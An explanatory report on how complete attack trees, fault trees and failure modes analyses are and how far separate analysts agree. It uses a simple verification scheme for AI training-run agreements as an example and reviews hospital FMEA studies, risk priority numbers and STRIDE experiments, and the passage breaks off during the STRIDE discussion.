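# Completeness and analyst variability in attack trees and failure modes analyses

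## Attack trees, failure modes tables and what it means for them to be complete

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could reach a harmful goal. The goal is at the top, and the diagram breaks it into smaller and smaller sub-goals, down to single steps that an attacker could carry out. The security expert Bruce Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999. They descend from the fault tree, a safety engineering tool that engineers at Bell Labs introduced in 1961 to study ballistic missiles. A fault tree looks the same but describes accidents, with an unwanted event at the top and component failures at the bottom. A failure modes table starts with the parts of a system and records how each can fail and what happens then. Engineers call this process failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA.

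These tools could be used to design checks on international agreements about AI. Suppose states agree to declare every large training run, the long computation that produces an advanced AI system. No single check would be sure to catch a violation, so a verification scheme would combine several *layers*, each meant to catch a violation even if the others fail. Its designers then need to know whether an opponent could defeat every layer at once by getting hold of a single thing. A tree or table can show this only for the things analysts have included, so its usefulness depends on how much they left out and whether anyone could detect the omissions.

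### How the trees and the table work

An attack tree has two basic kinds of branching. Under an OR node any one child is enough, while under an AND node the attacker needs all of them. Many versions add a third kind, written SAND, for steps that must happen in a given order. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), give the example of getting a free lunch. One branch of their tree, eating and running, is an AND node because the diner has to order a meal and ask for the bill, then leave without paying. Leaving is an OR node, since the diner can climb out of the bathroom window or run. This branch therefore contains two attacks, {order, bathroom window} and {order, run}, and the whole tree contains six.

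Mauw and Oostdijk propose that a tree's meaning is this list of attacks, which they call an attack suite. They build the list from the leaves up. A leaf contributes one single-step attack. An OR node pools the lists of its children. An AND node joins one attack from each child, in every possible combination. Any tree can be reduced to a flat one with a single branch per attack, and two trees have the same meaning exactly when their flat versions are the same. This matters when comparing the work of different analysts, because trees that look very different can represent the same analysis.

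The same reasoning applies to accidents. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that the basic forms of the two trees are mathematically identical and differ only in subject matter. In both, a combination of steps or failures that is already sufficient remains sufficient when more are added, so it is enough to know the combinations that contain nothing unnecessary. A *minimal attack set* is a set of steps that together achieve the attacker's goal but would not if any step were removed. The fault tree equivalent is a *minimal cut set*. If such a set has only one member, that member is a *single point of failure*. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes these one-event sets as often being weak links, where engineers concentrate their upgrades. The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and analysts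 of large fault trees sometimes compute only the sets with few members.

Attack trees and fault trees are usually calculated differently. In a fault tree, the probability of a failure is the total over all the ways it can happen. An attacker doesn't try every route and will probably choose the most promising one, so an attack tree is usually given the value of its best single attack. Budde and colleagues show a small tree whose probability is 0.455 by the first rule and 0.35 by the second, with the same values on the leaves. They add that the probability of an attack step is very hard to know. Analysts of attack trees therefore often work with cost, time or skill as well.

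A failure modes table works forwards from each cause to its effects, whereas a fault tree works backwards from an event to its causes. Analysts list the parts of a machine or the steps of a process, then record how each can fail, the effects nearby and on the whole system, and sometimes the cause. They usually also score each failure for severity, frequency and detectability, and many teams multiply the scores into a "risk priority number". The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the procedure for US military systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) is a later international standard.

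The Department of Defense says that failure modes analysis "documents all probable failures in a system within specified ground rules". How complete it is therefore depends on how someone sets the ground rules and judges which failures are probable. NASA is more explicit about fault trees, saying that the faults in one are "not exhaustive" and cover only those that the analyst considers realistic.

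### Three layers and a forgotten signing service

Here is a deliberately small case, much simpler than the published designs for verifying AI agreements. A state wants to carry out an undeclared AI training run and keep it hidden. Three layers stand in its way. The first is chip attestation, in which AI chips send out digitally signed reports of what they are running. The second is monitoring of the power use and network traffic of data centres. The third is on-site inspection, in which visiting inspectors compare the machines they find with a register. The run stays hidden only if the state defeats all three:

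- The undeclared training run stays hidden (AND)
  - *a*: defeat chip attestation
  - *p*: defeat power and network monitoring
  - *i*: defeat on-site inspection

The three leaves give the attacks {*a*}, {*p*} and {*i*}. The AND node combines one attack from each child, and since each child has only one, the result is {*a*, *p*, *i*}. The attacker needs all three steps, so this is the tree's only minimal attack set, and the tree has no single point of failure.

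Now suppose that the analysts forgot something. All three layers rely on one signing service, a computer system that uses secret keys to vouch for digital records. It certifies the chips' reports, the readings of the power and network meters, and the register that the inspectors bring with them. Whoever controls it can pass off false versions of all three. Call that step *s*. Each layer now has a second way to fall, and the tree becomes:

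(*a* OR *s*) AND (*p* OR *s*) AND (*i* OR *s*)

The AND node picks one option from each bracket, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. One of them is {*a*, *p*, *i*}, as before. The other seven all contain *s*, and since *s* on its own satisfies all three brackets, whatever else they contain is superfluous. Two minimal attack sets remain, {*a*, *p*, *i*} and {*s*}. The state needs one success where it seemed to need three. (Strictly, Mauw and Oostdijk's attack suite keeps all eight combinations, because they allow an attack to contain the same step several times. The reduction to minimal sets is the one that Budde and colleagues use.)

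Every statement in the first tree was true. The state does have to defeat all three layers. The mistake was the unspoken assumption that this takes three separate acts. Broad labels encourage this mistake. The leaf "defeat chip attestation" can be read to cover every way of doing so, including through the signing service, and an analyst can easily miss that it overlaps with its neighbours. Safety engineers call this pattern *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate components or layers at once. NASA gives the example of identical valves that are meant to back each other up but all fail because of the same manufacturing defect. Quantifying such shared causes is a difficult problem of its own.

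A failure modes table for the same scheme has the same gap in another form.

| Part | How it fails | Effect on the layers | Effect on the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Accepts forged reports | This layer is lost | Monitoring and inspection still work |
| Power and network monitoring | Accepts false readings | This layer is lost | Attestation and inspection still work |
| On-site inspection | Accepts a false register | This layer is lost | Attestation and monitoring still work |
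| Signing service (forgotten) | Certifies false records | All three layers are lost | The run stays hidden |

Without its last row, the table would show no single failure that brings down the scheme. NASA credits methods that work forwards from causes, as the table does, with an important role in ensuring completeness. An analyst who goes through a full inventory of parts will eventually reach the signing service without first having to imagine an attack on it, which is an advantage over the tree. But the inventory may well omit a service that an outside contractor runs. The table also misses the combination {*a*, *p*, *i*}, because it takes failures one at a time.

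Designers can also draw up a *dependency map*, which lists what each layer relies on. For attestation, it would list the chips' own keys and the signing service; for monitoring, the meters and the signing service; and for inspection, the inspectors, their access to the site, the register and the signing service. Anything listed under every layer is a candidate single point of failure. This is the quickest way to find {*s*}, but again only if somebody listed the signing service.

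If the other figures are right, leaving an attack out of a tree can make a system look stronger than it is, but never weaker. This is because adding an attack can lower the cost of the cheapest one or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Suppose *a* costs 10, *p* 20, *i* 30 and *s* 5. The cheapest attack then costs 60 in the first tree and 5 in the corrected one. Superfluous branches do less harm. In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) expect an incomplete or imprecise tree to give inaccurate estimates, and irrelevant branches mainly to lengthen the analysis.

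### Agreement, validity and completeness

People can assess such analyses for agreement, validity and completeness. *Agreement* is how far independent analysts of the same system produce the same items and scores. *Validity* is whether their results are true of the system, meaning that the listed attacks would work and the scores fit. *Completeness* is the share of the real ways the system could fail or be attacked that the analysis lists.

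Suppose four analysts work separately on the three-layer scheme and each lists only the attack {*a*, *p*, *i*}. They agree perfectly, and the attack is valid because it would succeed. But they have found only one of the two minimal attack sets, and they have missed the scheme's only single point of failure, which is what the designers wanted to know about. If all four then write that the scheme has no single point of failure, they will all be wrong despite their agreement.

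Analysts can also agree poorly and still produce a complete pooled list, as when two of them find only {*a*, *p*, *i*} and the other two find only {*s*}. Measuring agreement is still useful, because when two lists of attacks differ, at least one has a gap or a mistake. The level of disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the amount of error, but no upper bound.

Analysts can also agree for reasons unrelated to the system. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, a survey of formal work on attack trees, warn that two experts' trees for one system might differ in size, structure and even the attacks they capture. Analysts often start from a library of known attack patterns, but in their view this may produce generic trees that miss the subtleties of the system. Two analysts who start from the same library will presumably agree more than two who don't, and neither will find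 the signing service unless the library suggests it. Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, in *Attack trees* (2019), describe a bias that comes from an analyst's own experience. Someone whose burglar alarm can be switched off from outside the house may assume that every burglar disarms the alarm before opening the door, and so leave out attacks in which the burglar enters first.

A figure for completeness means little unless the analysts say whether they counted attack classes or instances. An *attack class* is a kind of attack that rests on one principle, and an instance is a particular way to carry it out. For example, corrupting a service that several checks trust is a class, and stealing that service's keys or bribing its operator are instances. A list can contain dozens of instances and still lack a whole class. A missing class is usually the more serious gap, because safeguards against the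 listed attacks may not protect against it.

Completeness also depends on the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about who attacks and with what access and means. If the threat model rules out any access to the signing service, then {*s*} is outside the scope of the analysis and the analysts have made no mistake by omitting it, although whoever wrote the threat model may have been wrong to rule out that access. Often nobody has written a threat model. In *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling*, Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues (2023) draw an ordinary-looking tree for breaking into a server, with branches for eavesdropping on a password, guessing it by brute force and using an exploit. They point out that the tree rests on hidden assumptions about the attacker and the system, which make it impossible to determine how faithfully it captures the relevant attacks.

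### Complete for the model, complete for the world

Some researchers have tried to base completeness on something firmer than the analyst's judgement. They first describe the system in a formal language, typically as a *transition system*, which is a set of states and the moves between them. A computer can then compare the tree with this description.

Audinot and colleagues do this one branching at a time. They compare the paths through the model that achieve a node's goal with the paths that its children describe. If every path the children describe achieves the goal, they call the result an under-match, which corresponds to validity within the model. If the children cover every path that achieves the goal, they call it an over-match, which corresponds to completeness within the model. A tree with both properties at a node matches the system there.

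Pinchinat and colleagues define a tree's *missing attacks* using the paths that its attacks follow through the model. A missing attack is any path in the model that the tree does not cover, that starts at the first state of one of those paths and ends at the last state of the same or another one, and that visits no state twice.

Their example is a building with two alarms. A burglar can disable alarm 1 and then alarm 2, disable alarm 2 and then alarm 1, or shut down the power, which silences both at once. An analyst who cares only about alarm 1 draws a tree with one leaf, "disable alarm 1". By the definition, this tree is missing three attacks, including the power shutdown. An owner who had protected the building only against tampering with alarm 1 would want to know that shutting down the power also silences it.

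Pinchinat and colleagues leave experts to decide whether a path found by the check is really an attack. They prove that deciding whether a tree has any missing attacks is co-NP-hard, so on the usual assumptions of computer science no method will be fast on every large model. Their prototype program solves a narrower problem, checking whether a tree covers one given sequence of actions. Their definition of a missing attack also depends on the tree being examined, so a route to a harmful state doesn't count as missing if none of the listed attacks reaches that state.

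To apply the check to the three-layer scheme, we can use a simple model with eight states, one for each combination of defeated layers, and three kinds of move, *a*, *p* and *i*. Six paths lead from "none defeated" to "all defeated", one for each order of the moves, and the AND node covers all six. A computer could therefore prove that the tree has no missing attacks relative to this model. If we add *s* to the model as a move that leads straight from the first state to the last, the same check finds an attack missing from the tree. The earlier proof was still correct, but its model left out the signing service, which the real scheme has.

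Completeness can mean two things for an attack tree. *Completeness relative to a model* is the share of the model's possible attacks that appear in the tree. In principle a computer can calculate it, and it can reach 100 per cent. *Completeness relative to the world* is the share of real attacks that appear in the tree. Nobody can calculate this directly, because nobody has a full list of real attacks.

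The same distinction applies to programs that generate attack trees. Gadyatskaya and colleagues describe these programs as generally working in three steps: someone specifies the system, a model checker (a program that explores every possible behaviour of a specification) searches the specification for attacks, and another program arranges the attacks as a tree. Because the search is exhaustive, completeness can be guaranteed mathematically. Wideł and colleagues say the method is proven on the condition that the specification "is available and is correct".

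*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) lists the inputs that generators need, which show how much that condition covers. ATSyRA, a tool that draws trees for break-ins at military buildings, needs a formal description of the building and of the attacker's capabilities. A generator for computer networks needs the configuration of the network and of each machine, and descriptions of the exploits an attacker might use. An exploit that nobody described cannot appear in the output, however thorough the search. The generator would turn the eight-state model above into a tree with one attack, {*a*, *p*, *i*}, and could correctly certify the tree as complete for that model.

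Incomplete knowledge need not lead to an omission if the analyst is aware of the gap. Audinot and colleagues model a building with a safe in the second of two rooms, behind two locked doors and a camera. The second room also has a window, and the analyst can't tell whether it will be open. They leave the state of the window unspecified in the model, so the analysis still finds the attack in which a burglar climbs through it. If the analyst had forgotten the window, the model would have had no variable for it. The analysis would then have listed only the routes through the doors, and the list would still have been complete for the model.

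*On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (Mantel and Probst, 2019) requires a model to faithfully capture every aspect of the situation that is relevant to the attacks, but advises against cluttering it, since too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. This advice is sensible but somewhat circular, because the modeller has to decide what is relevant before knowing what the attacks are. The paper also shows that there are several reasonable criteria for a successful attack, which differ, for example, in whether the attacker's goal has to hold permanently or only at some moment. A generator therefore needs a rule for whether a training run "stays hidden" if inspectors uncover it a month after it has finished, and the choice of rule can change the list of attacks.

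Language models now draft attack trees too. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that does this, and the system's developers are still collecting human experts' judgements of its output. A language model might well suggest a signing service that no specification mentioned, but it can't prove that the tree is correct by drafting alone. Gadyatskaya and colleagues note that methods which start from informal descriptions lack formal guarantees of correctness. That limitation applies to a language model's draft much as it does to a human analyst's.

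### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have had to state in official documents what their fault trees leave out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases some of its decisions on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts combine many fault trees to estimate how often a reactor would have a serious accident. The 2017 revision of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) sorts the gaps in analysts' knowledge into three kinds.

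*Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers that go into a model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts express it as a range or a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. *Model uncertainty* arises where there are several ways to represent something and no consensus on which is right. One example from the NRC is how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling. Analysts typically choose one approach, then test whether another would change the result. *Completeness uncertainty* comes from contributors to risk that are not in the model.

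In the three-layer scheme, the cost of deceiving the inspectors is subject to parameter uncertainty. Whether the state has to deceive the power meters throughout the run, or only on the days when someone looks at the readings, is a question of model uncertainty. The omission of the signing service falls under completeness uncertainty, and careful work on the other two kinds does not reveal it. An analyst can put generous ranges around the costs of *a*, *p* and *i* and repeat the calculation ten thousand times without ever including the cost of *s*.

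The NRC further divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown. Known gaps are things analysts left out on purpose. For example, a plant may have no analysis of earthquakes, or its engineers may have left out fires started by an earthquake because they believed the contribution was negligible. But the NRC also includes mechanisms that analysts omit because "their potential existence has not been recognized", which sound more like unknown gaps.

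Known and unknown gaps have different remedies. For a known gap, the NRC accepts a bounding analysis, in which analysts assume something at least as bad as the truth and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the designers of the verification scheme had knowingly left out the bribery of inspectors, they could assume that inspection fails completely and check whether attestation and monitoring are enough by themselves. Analysts can only make such an assumption about a gap they have identified, so the NRC restricts the method to known gaps and leaves unknown ones to other means, such as safety margins.

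In a reactor, a safety margin might be a thicker wall than the calculation requires. The natural counterpart in a verification scheme is an additional layer, but how much it helps depends on whether it shares a dependency the designers have missed. Suppose they add a fourth layer, *f*, whose records also pass through the signing service. The tree gains another bracket, (*f* OR *s*), and the minimal attack sets become {*a*, *p*, *i*, *f*} and {*s*}. The new layer adds a step to the listed attack but leaves the unlisted attack, {*s*}, as easy as before.

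## How far teams agree on failure modes, and which failures they miss

A forgotten signing service would worry designers less if they could count on a second team to notice it. Few researchers have checked whether separate teams produce the same failure modes table for the same system. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff use the method to look for ways treatment could go wrong.

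### Two teams and one antibiotic process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, returned to an experiment they had run in 2009 with staff from two large teaching hospitals in England. They had invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers, and the 14 who took part formed two teams, each with a mix of professions. Both teams separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. Each team mapped the process, listed the ways it could fail, scored each failure and recommended changes.

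The two maps were much alike, with the same five main steps: starting the drug, prescribing it, administering it, monitoring it, and stopping or continuing the treatment. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also scored severity and detectability very differently, so they arrived at different priorities.

The researchers reported the overlap as 17 per cent, which is easy to misread. They divided the 17 shared failures by the 100 entries on the two lists together. But each shared failure accounts for two of those entries, so even two identical lists of 50 would score only 50 per cent on this measure. Two other measures run all the way from 0 to 100 per cent:

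| Measure | Calculation | Result | Result if the lists were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failures as a share of all entries | 17 / 100 | 17% | 50% |
| Shared failures as a share of each list | 17 / 50 | 34% | 100% |
| Shared failures as a share of distinct failures | 17 / 83 | about 20% | 100% |

The number of distinct failures is 83 because 100 entries minus 17 duplicates leaves 83. Statisticians call the last measure the Jaccard index.

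Each team also missed 33 failures that the other found. If all 83 failures on the two lists were real, neither team listed more than 60 per cent of the ways the process could fail. The share was lower if both teams missed some of the same failures, and the small overlap between their lists suggests that they missed many.

Two teams are a small sample, though, and some of the difference may come from differences in how the hospitals work. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, avoided the second problem by studying a single service, a network of London clinics that monitors patients on the anti-clotting drug warfarin. They gave the same ready-made process map to two groups of five people with matching professions. One group listed 72 risks using a version of failure modes analysis adapted for healthcare. The other listed 61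 using a structured "what if" technique, in which a facilitator goes through the map asking what would happen if a step went wrong.

Even with partial matches included, fewer than half of the risks on either list had a counterpart on the other. If a partial match counts as half, the two groups had about a fifth of the distinct risks in common, similar to the share in the antibiotic experiment. If only full matches count, the share falls to about 14 per cent.

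As that range suggests, deciding whether two entries match is a matter of judgement. Potts and colleagues recorded a partial match where one group wrote that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs and the other that they might fail to identify a patient's special requirements. Two of the researchers had first compared the lists independently, and their verdicts had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then settled their differences by discussion. Any figure for overlap therefore depends partly on who did the matching and how strict they were.

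The two groups differed over the worst risks as well as minor ones. The failure modes group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks that it wanted to analyse further. The "what if" group had no full match for any of them and no partial match for seven, including recording an incorrect dose. The groups used different methods and had different amounts of time (six hours against two), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the people from that of the method.

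### Recorded incidents that nobody had listed

Comparing two lists can't reveal what is missing from both. Shebl and colleagues therefore checked the antibiotic teams' lists against three years of reports in the hospitals' incident database. They found 52 incidents involving the two drugs, 22 of them within the scope of the analyses. Thirteen of the 22 were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route of administration.

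Neither team listed omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database, so pooling their lists would not have filled the gap. The gap is strange because both teams had "administering the antibiotics" on their maps, and the simplest way for a step to fail is for nobody to do it. The nine unlisted incidents represent only two kinds of failure, though, and two more lines in the table would have covered them all. Counting incidents can therefore overstate how many separate mistakes a team made.

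Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar pattern at a UK centre that treats lung cancer with radiotherapy. A team of seven listed 36 failures. Over two years, staff had reported 38 relevant incidents, and 13 of them matched nothing on the list. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were scans that staff didn't take when due, one was a technical fault, and one was a failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment. Gilmore and Rowbottom observe that the team had mostly discussed wrong actions, rather than delays and actions that nobody took. They suggest that future teams ask, for every step on the map, what makes sure it happens.

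The proportion of unlisted incidents is fairly steady across studies. It was 41 per cent for the antibiotics and 34 per cent at the lung cancer centre. Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite a radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues with a figure of 39 per cent (13 of 33), and *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* (2013) cites one with 42 per cent.

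Incident databases are themselves very incomplete, so we can't conclude that these teams' lists were about 60 per cent complete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up about 6 per cent of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' records, and another study in which spontaneous reports identified 1 per cent of prescribing errors. The reports aren't a random sample either. At the lung cancer centre, physicists and radiographers had filed all 38 reports, and doctors had filed none.

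The unlisted incidents were also mostly mild. Staff had classed the antibiotic incidents that matched the teams' lists as causing minor harm or none, and the failures that Gilmore and Rowbottom added to their table after reading the reports had an average severity below 3 out of 10. The team may therefore have concentrated on the failures that mattered. But the databases are weak evidence on whether teams overlook rare and severe failures, which are the most worrying kind for a verification scheme. The lung cancer service treated 750 patients in those two years, so a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 treatments would probably not have shown up.

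Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to the 56 people who had not taken part in the original meetings. After three weeks of reminders, they had three replies, all from senior doctors. One was content with the analysis, and another questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales. The third pointed out important steps that the two teams had missed, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Three replies are far too few to estimate how much the teams had missed overall.

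### What is wrong with the risk priority number

Teams usually can't deal with every failure they list, so they rank them. The usual ranking is by risk priority number (RPN), with scores that typically run from 1 to 10:

RPN = severity × probability × detectability

A high detectability score means that a failure is hard to detect. Failure modes analysis is still widely used. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) covers 62 studies, 48 of which used the method in its standard form or close to it.

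The three scores multiplied in the RPN are *ordinal*, meaning that they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. Multiplication would make sense if they were real quantities, since the harm per failure, times the number of failures per year, times the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, gives the expected harm per year from unnoticed failures. On the scale that the antibiotic teams used, a probability score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore makes a failure six times as frequent, while going from 8 to 9 makes it roughly eight times as frequent but raises the RPN by only an eighth.

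The choice of labels is also arbitrary. Suppose a hospital changes the 8 on its severity scale to 16 and raises the higher scores to keep the order. The order of severity stays the same, but the RPNs of failures that scored 8 double, and those failures may overtake others in the ranking. The RPN ranking can therefore change when only the labels do, so it can't be a fact about the hospital.

Shebl and colleagues illustrate the trouble with two failures that start out equal, an example that they take from the engineer J. B. Bowles:

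| Severity | Probability | Detectability | RPN | RPN with one more point of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

If a team adds a point to the severity of only the first failure, that failure leads 256 to 192. If it adds the point to only the second, the second leads 216 to 192. If it adds a point to both, the milder, more frequent failure leads the severe one 256 to 216. In this example, a one-point difference of opinion on a ten-point scale decides which failure gets attention first.

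Bowles also noted that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products of three scores, and the highest possible value below 1,000 is 900. Many combinations of scores share a value. For example, 24 combinations produce 72, and they can describe very different risks.

At the lung cancer centre, the team gave treatment of the wrong patient the maximum severity of 10, but only 2 for probability and 2 for detectability. Its RPN, the product of the three scores, was 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. The decision to coach a patient's breathing unnecessarily during treatment ranked first, with an RPN of 400. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend replacing the product with a three-digit code that puts severity first, and only four of the top ten failures under that code were in the top ten by RPN. The failure of a shared signing service would probably also rank low by RPN, because the designers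 would presumably think it unlikely, even though it would be disastrous.

### How much individual scores differ

Disagreements are often much larger than one point. At the lung cancer centre, team members first scored 34 failures on their own. For 17 of these, their scores on at least one of the three scales were more than 5 points apart, and for 10 the gap was 7 points or more. Much of the disagreement arose because members imagined different versions of the same failure. For example, a planner who wrongly overrides the tissue density on a scan may have missed a bubble of gas or may have treated a whole lung as solid tissue. The team agreed on scores at a meeting, but these depended on which version it had in mind. For errors in outlining the tumour, it chose a severe version and gave it an RPN of 120. Gilmore and Rowbottom later scored a subtler version, which is less harmful but more frequent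 and harder to spot, and its RPN was 240.

In a master's thesis, *Investigation of human subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, Banghart (2016) asked 15 aerospace practitioners to individually rate the severity of failures from three aircraft systems on a four-level scale. They had only a description of one system, a description and unrelated failure data for another, and relevant failure data for the third. They put 56 per cent of their ratings in the most severe category when they had no data, but only 26 per cent when they had relevant data. With relevant data, their ratings were spread almost evenly over all four levels. Banghart concluded that more information reduced both caution and consensus, and that experience made no significant difference.

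His design can't really support the first conclusion. Practitioners without data rated the flight controls and those with relevant data rated the hydraulics, so the difference in ratings may be due to the systems rather than the data. He also pooled the ratings of three failures for each system. If practitioners had agreed perfectly that one failure was catastrophic, one critical and one marginal, their pooled ratings would have been spread evenly over three levels, and his analysis would have treated that as disagreement. The finding on experience is weak because only four participants were experienced.

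*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario spent about three years developing a shared list of 63 radiotherapy failures. Their scores moved closer together after they rewrote vague entries as concrete scenarios. They still didn't agree on everything, and they disagreed most about detectability, partly because their centres have different equipment and routines.

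The physicists tried action priority, an alternative to the RPN that car industry bodies introduced in 2019. Instead of multiplying the scores, analysts look up each combination in a table that gives most weight to severity and assigns a high, medium or low priority. This avoids the faulty arithmetic, but analysts still have to decide whose scores to use. With the group's average scores, 8 of the 63 failures had high or medium priority. With the highest score anyone had given on each scale, 38 did, and with the lowest probability, highest severity and average detectability, 7 did. The traditional rule, which picks out the top quarter by RPN and anything with a severity of 8 or more, selected 24, 30 and 30 in the same three cases. Rangel and colleagues think that action priority is less affected by differences in scoring, but that is hard to reconcile with these counts.

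They also noticed that, under the traditional rule, a failure's rating depends on what else is on the list. Their list went from 46 entries to 37 and then to 63, and each revision moved the boundary of the top quarter and changed which failures counted as high-risk. Leaving out some failures can therefore distort the priority of the ones a team includes.

We learn less about disagreement from other recent studies than we could have. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored the failures independently before the team settled on consensus scores, but nobody formally recorded how much the two physicists' scores differed. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026) warns against comparing RPNs across the treatment types its participants studied, because separate groups produced them. The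 advice is sensible, but it implies that an RPN means little outside the group that assigned it.

### Is it enough to map the process together?

Supporters can accept all this and still argue that the numbers matter less than the mapping, through which people from different professions learn together how their system works. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) conclude that the method takes a great deal of time and lacks reliability and validity as a way of ranking failures, but that the joint mapping "seems valuable". Ashley, Armitage and Neary (2010), in *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care*, call the method a useful addition to the patient safety toolkit and advise a team to set aside 10 to 15 hours of meetings for its first analysis, even of a narrow topic.

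Some evidence supports this reply. The antibiotic teams drew similar maps, and one of the researchers documented the same main steps after shadowing pharmacists on the wards for two weeks. In the warfarin study, four of the five people in the failure modes group said the workshop had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, compared with one of the five in the shorter "what if" workshop.

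*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the method at a Finnish children's hospital. Small teams analysed eight processes, found 59 failures and planned 52 corrective actions, and the researchers judged the method suitable. But each process had only one team, which scored by consensus, so the trial couldn't show whether another team would have found the same failures. Staff had proposed 19 analyses and dropped seven for lack of time. The researchers also say that studies of the method usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report that failures became less common afterwards, so whether joint mapping makes a system safer is largely untested.

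A good map evidently doesn't lead to a complete list of failures. The antibiotic teams had nearly the same map but found mostly different failures, and the warfarin groups had exactly the same map. A shared map can also give a group false confidence. Nine of the ten people in the warfarin workshops said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in the care of patients. Yet earlier incident investigations and staff interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors. These risks were largely absent from both lists, and the map covered only what the service itself controlled. The failure modes group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue, but left it out of the final table because it didn't fit the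 structure of the exercise.

A verification scheme has the same kind of boundaries. If the teams responsible for attestation, monitoring and inspection each map only what they control, they may all leave out the signing service. Potts and colleagues suggest that teams write down issues that seem out of scope, instead of rejecting them, and regularly review whether the scope should change. For the three-layer scheme, teams would record that each layer relies on outside certification, even if no one taking part in the analysis is responsible for it.

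## How far analysts agree on attack trees and threat lists

The hospital teams were looking for accidents, but the designers of a verification scheme also have to find deliberate attacks. Researchers have mostly used software to test how well people do this. Many of their experiments use STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types, and most of the participants are students.

### The STRIDE checklist

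STRIDE is an acronym of six threat types. The examples here come from the three-layer scheme.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | An unregistered chip poses as a registered one |
| Tampering | Altering data or software without permission | Staff change the power readings |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An operator denies having certified a false record |
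| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | The state learns which sites inspectors will visit |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | A flood of traffic stops the network monitor from recording |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access rights one shouldn't have | A technician gains the use of the signing keys |

An analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. Its four kinds of element are external entities (such as users), processes (such as running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. STRIDE pairs each kind with certain threat types. The analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for an external entity, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data flow or data store, and all six STRIDE threat types for a process. For each pair of element and threat type, the analyst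 then goes through a catalogue of ready-made trees whose leaves are concrete threats, and decides which threats apply.

The signing service would be a process, so an analyst using STRIDE would have to consider all six threat types for it. One of these, elevation of privilege, leads fairly directly to the attack {*s*}. But this only works if the signing service is in the diagram.

### What 57 students found and missed

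*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many threats people overlook when using STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science worked in 14 teams on the design of an online newspaper platform, with about 50 pages of documentation. The main results come from the ten teams of the first two years. Each team had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home, and the project counted towards the students' grades. The students were new to STRIDE, but their course gave them more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

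Two of the researchers, both security experts, prepared a reference list by deciding which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the platform, assuming it had no authentication, logging or encryption. Each then separately checked the teams' reports against the list. They disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent of the 260 threats the teams reported. Matching was much less contentious than in the warfarin study, probably because the catalogue gave both experts a fixed set of entries.

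The experts counted each kind of threat only once, so a team that noted eavesdropping on one data flow didn't have to note it again for the others. Repeating each threat for every element would have produced 214 entries on average, compared with about 60 when each kind was counted once.

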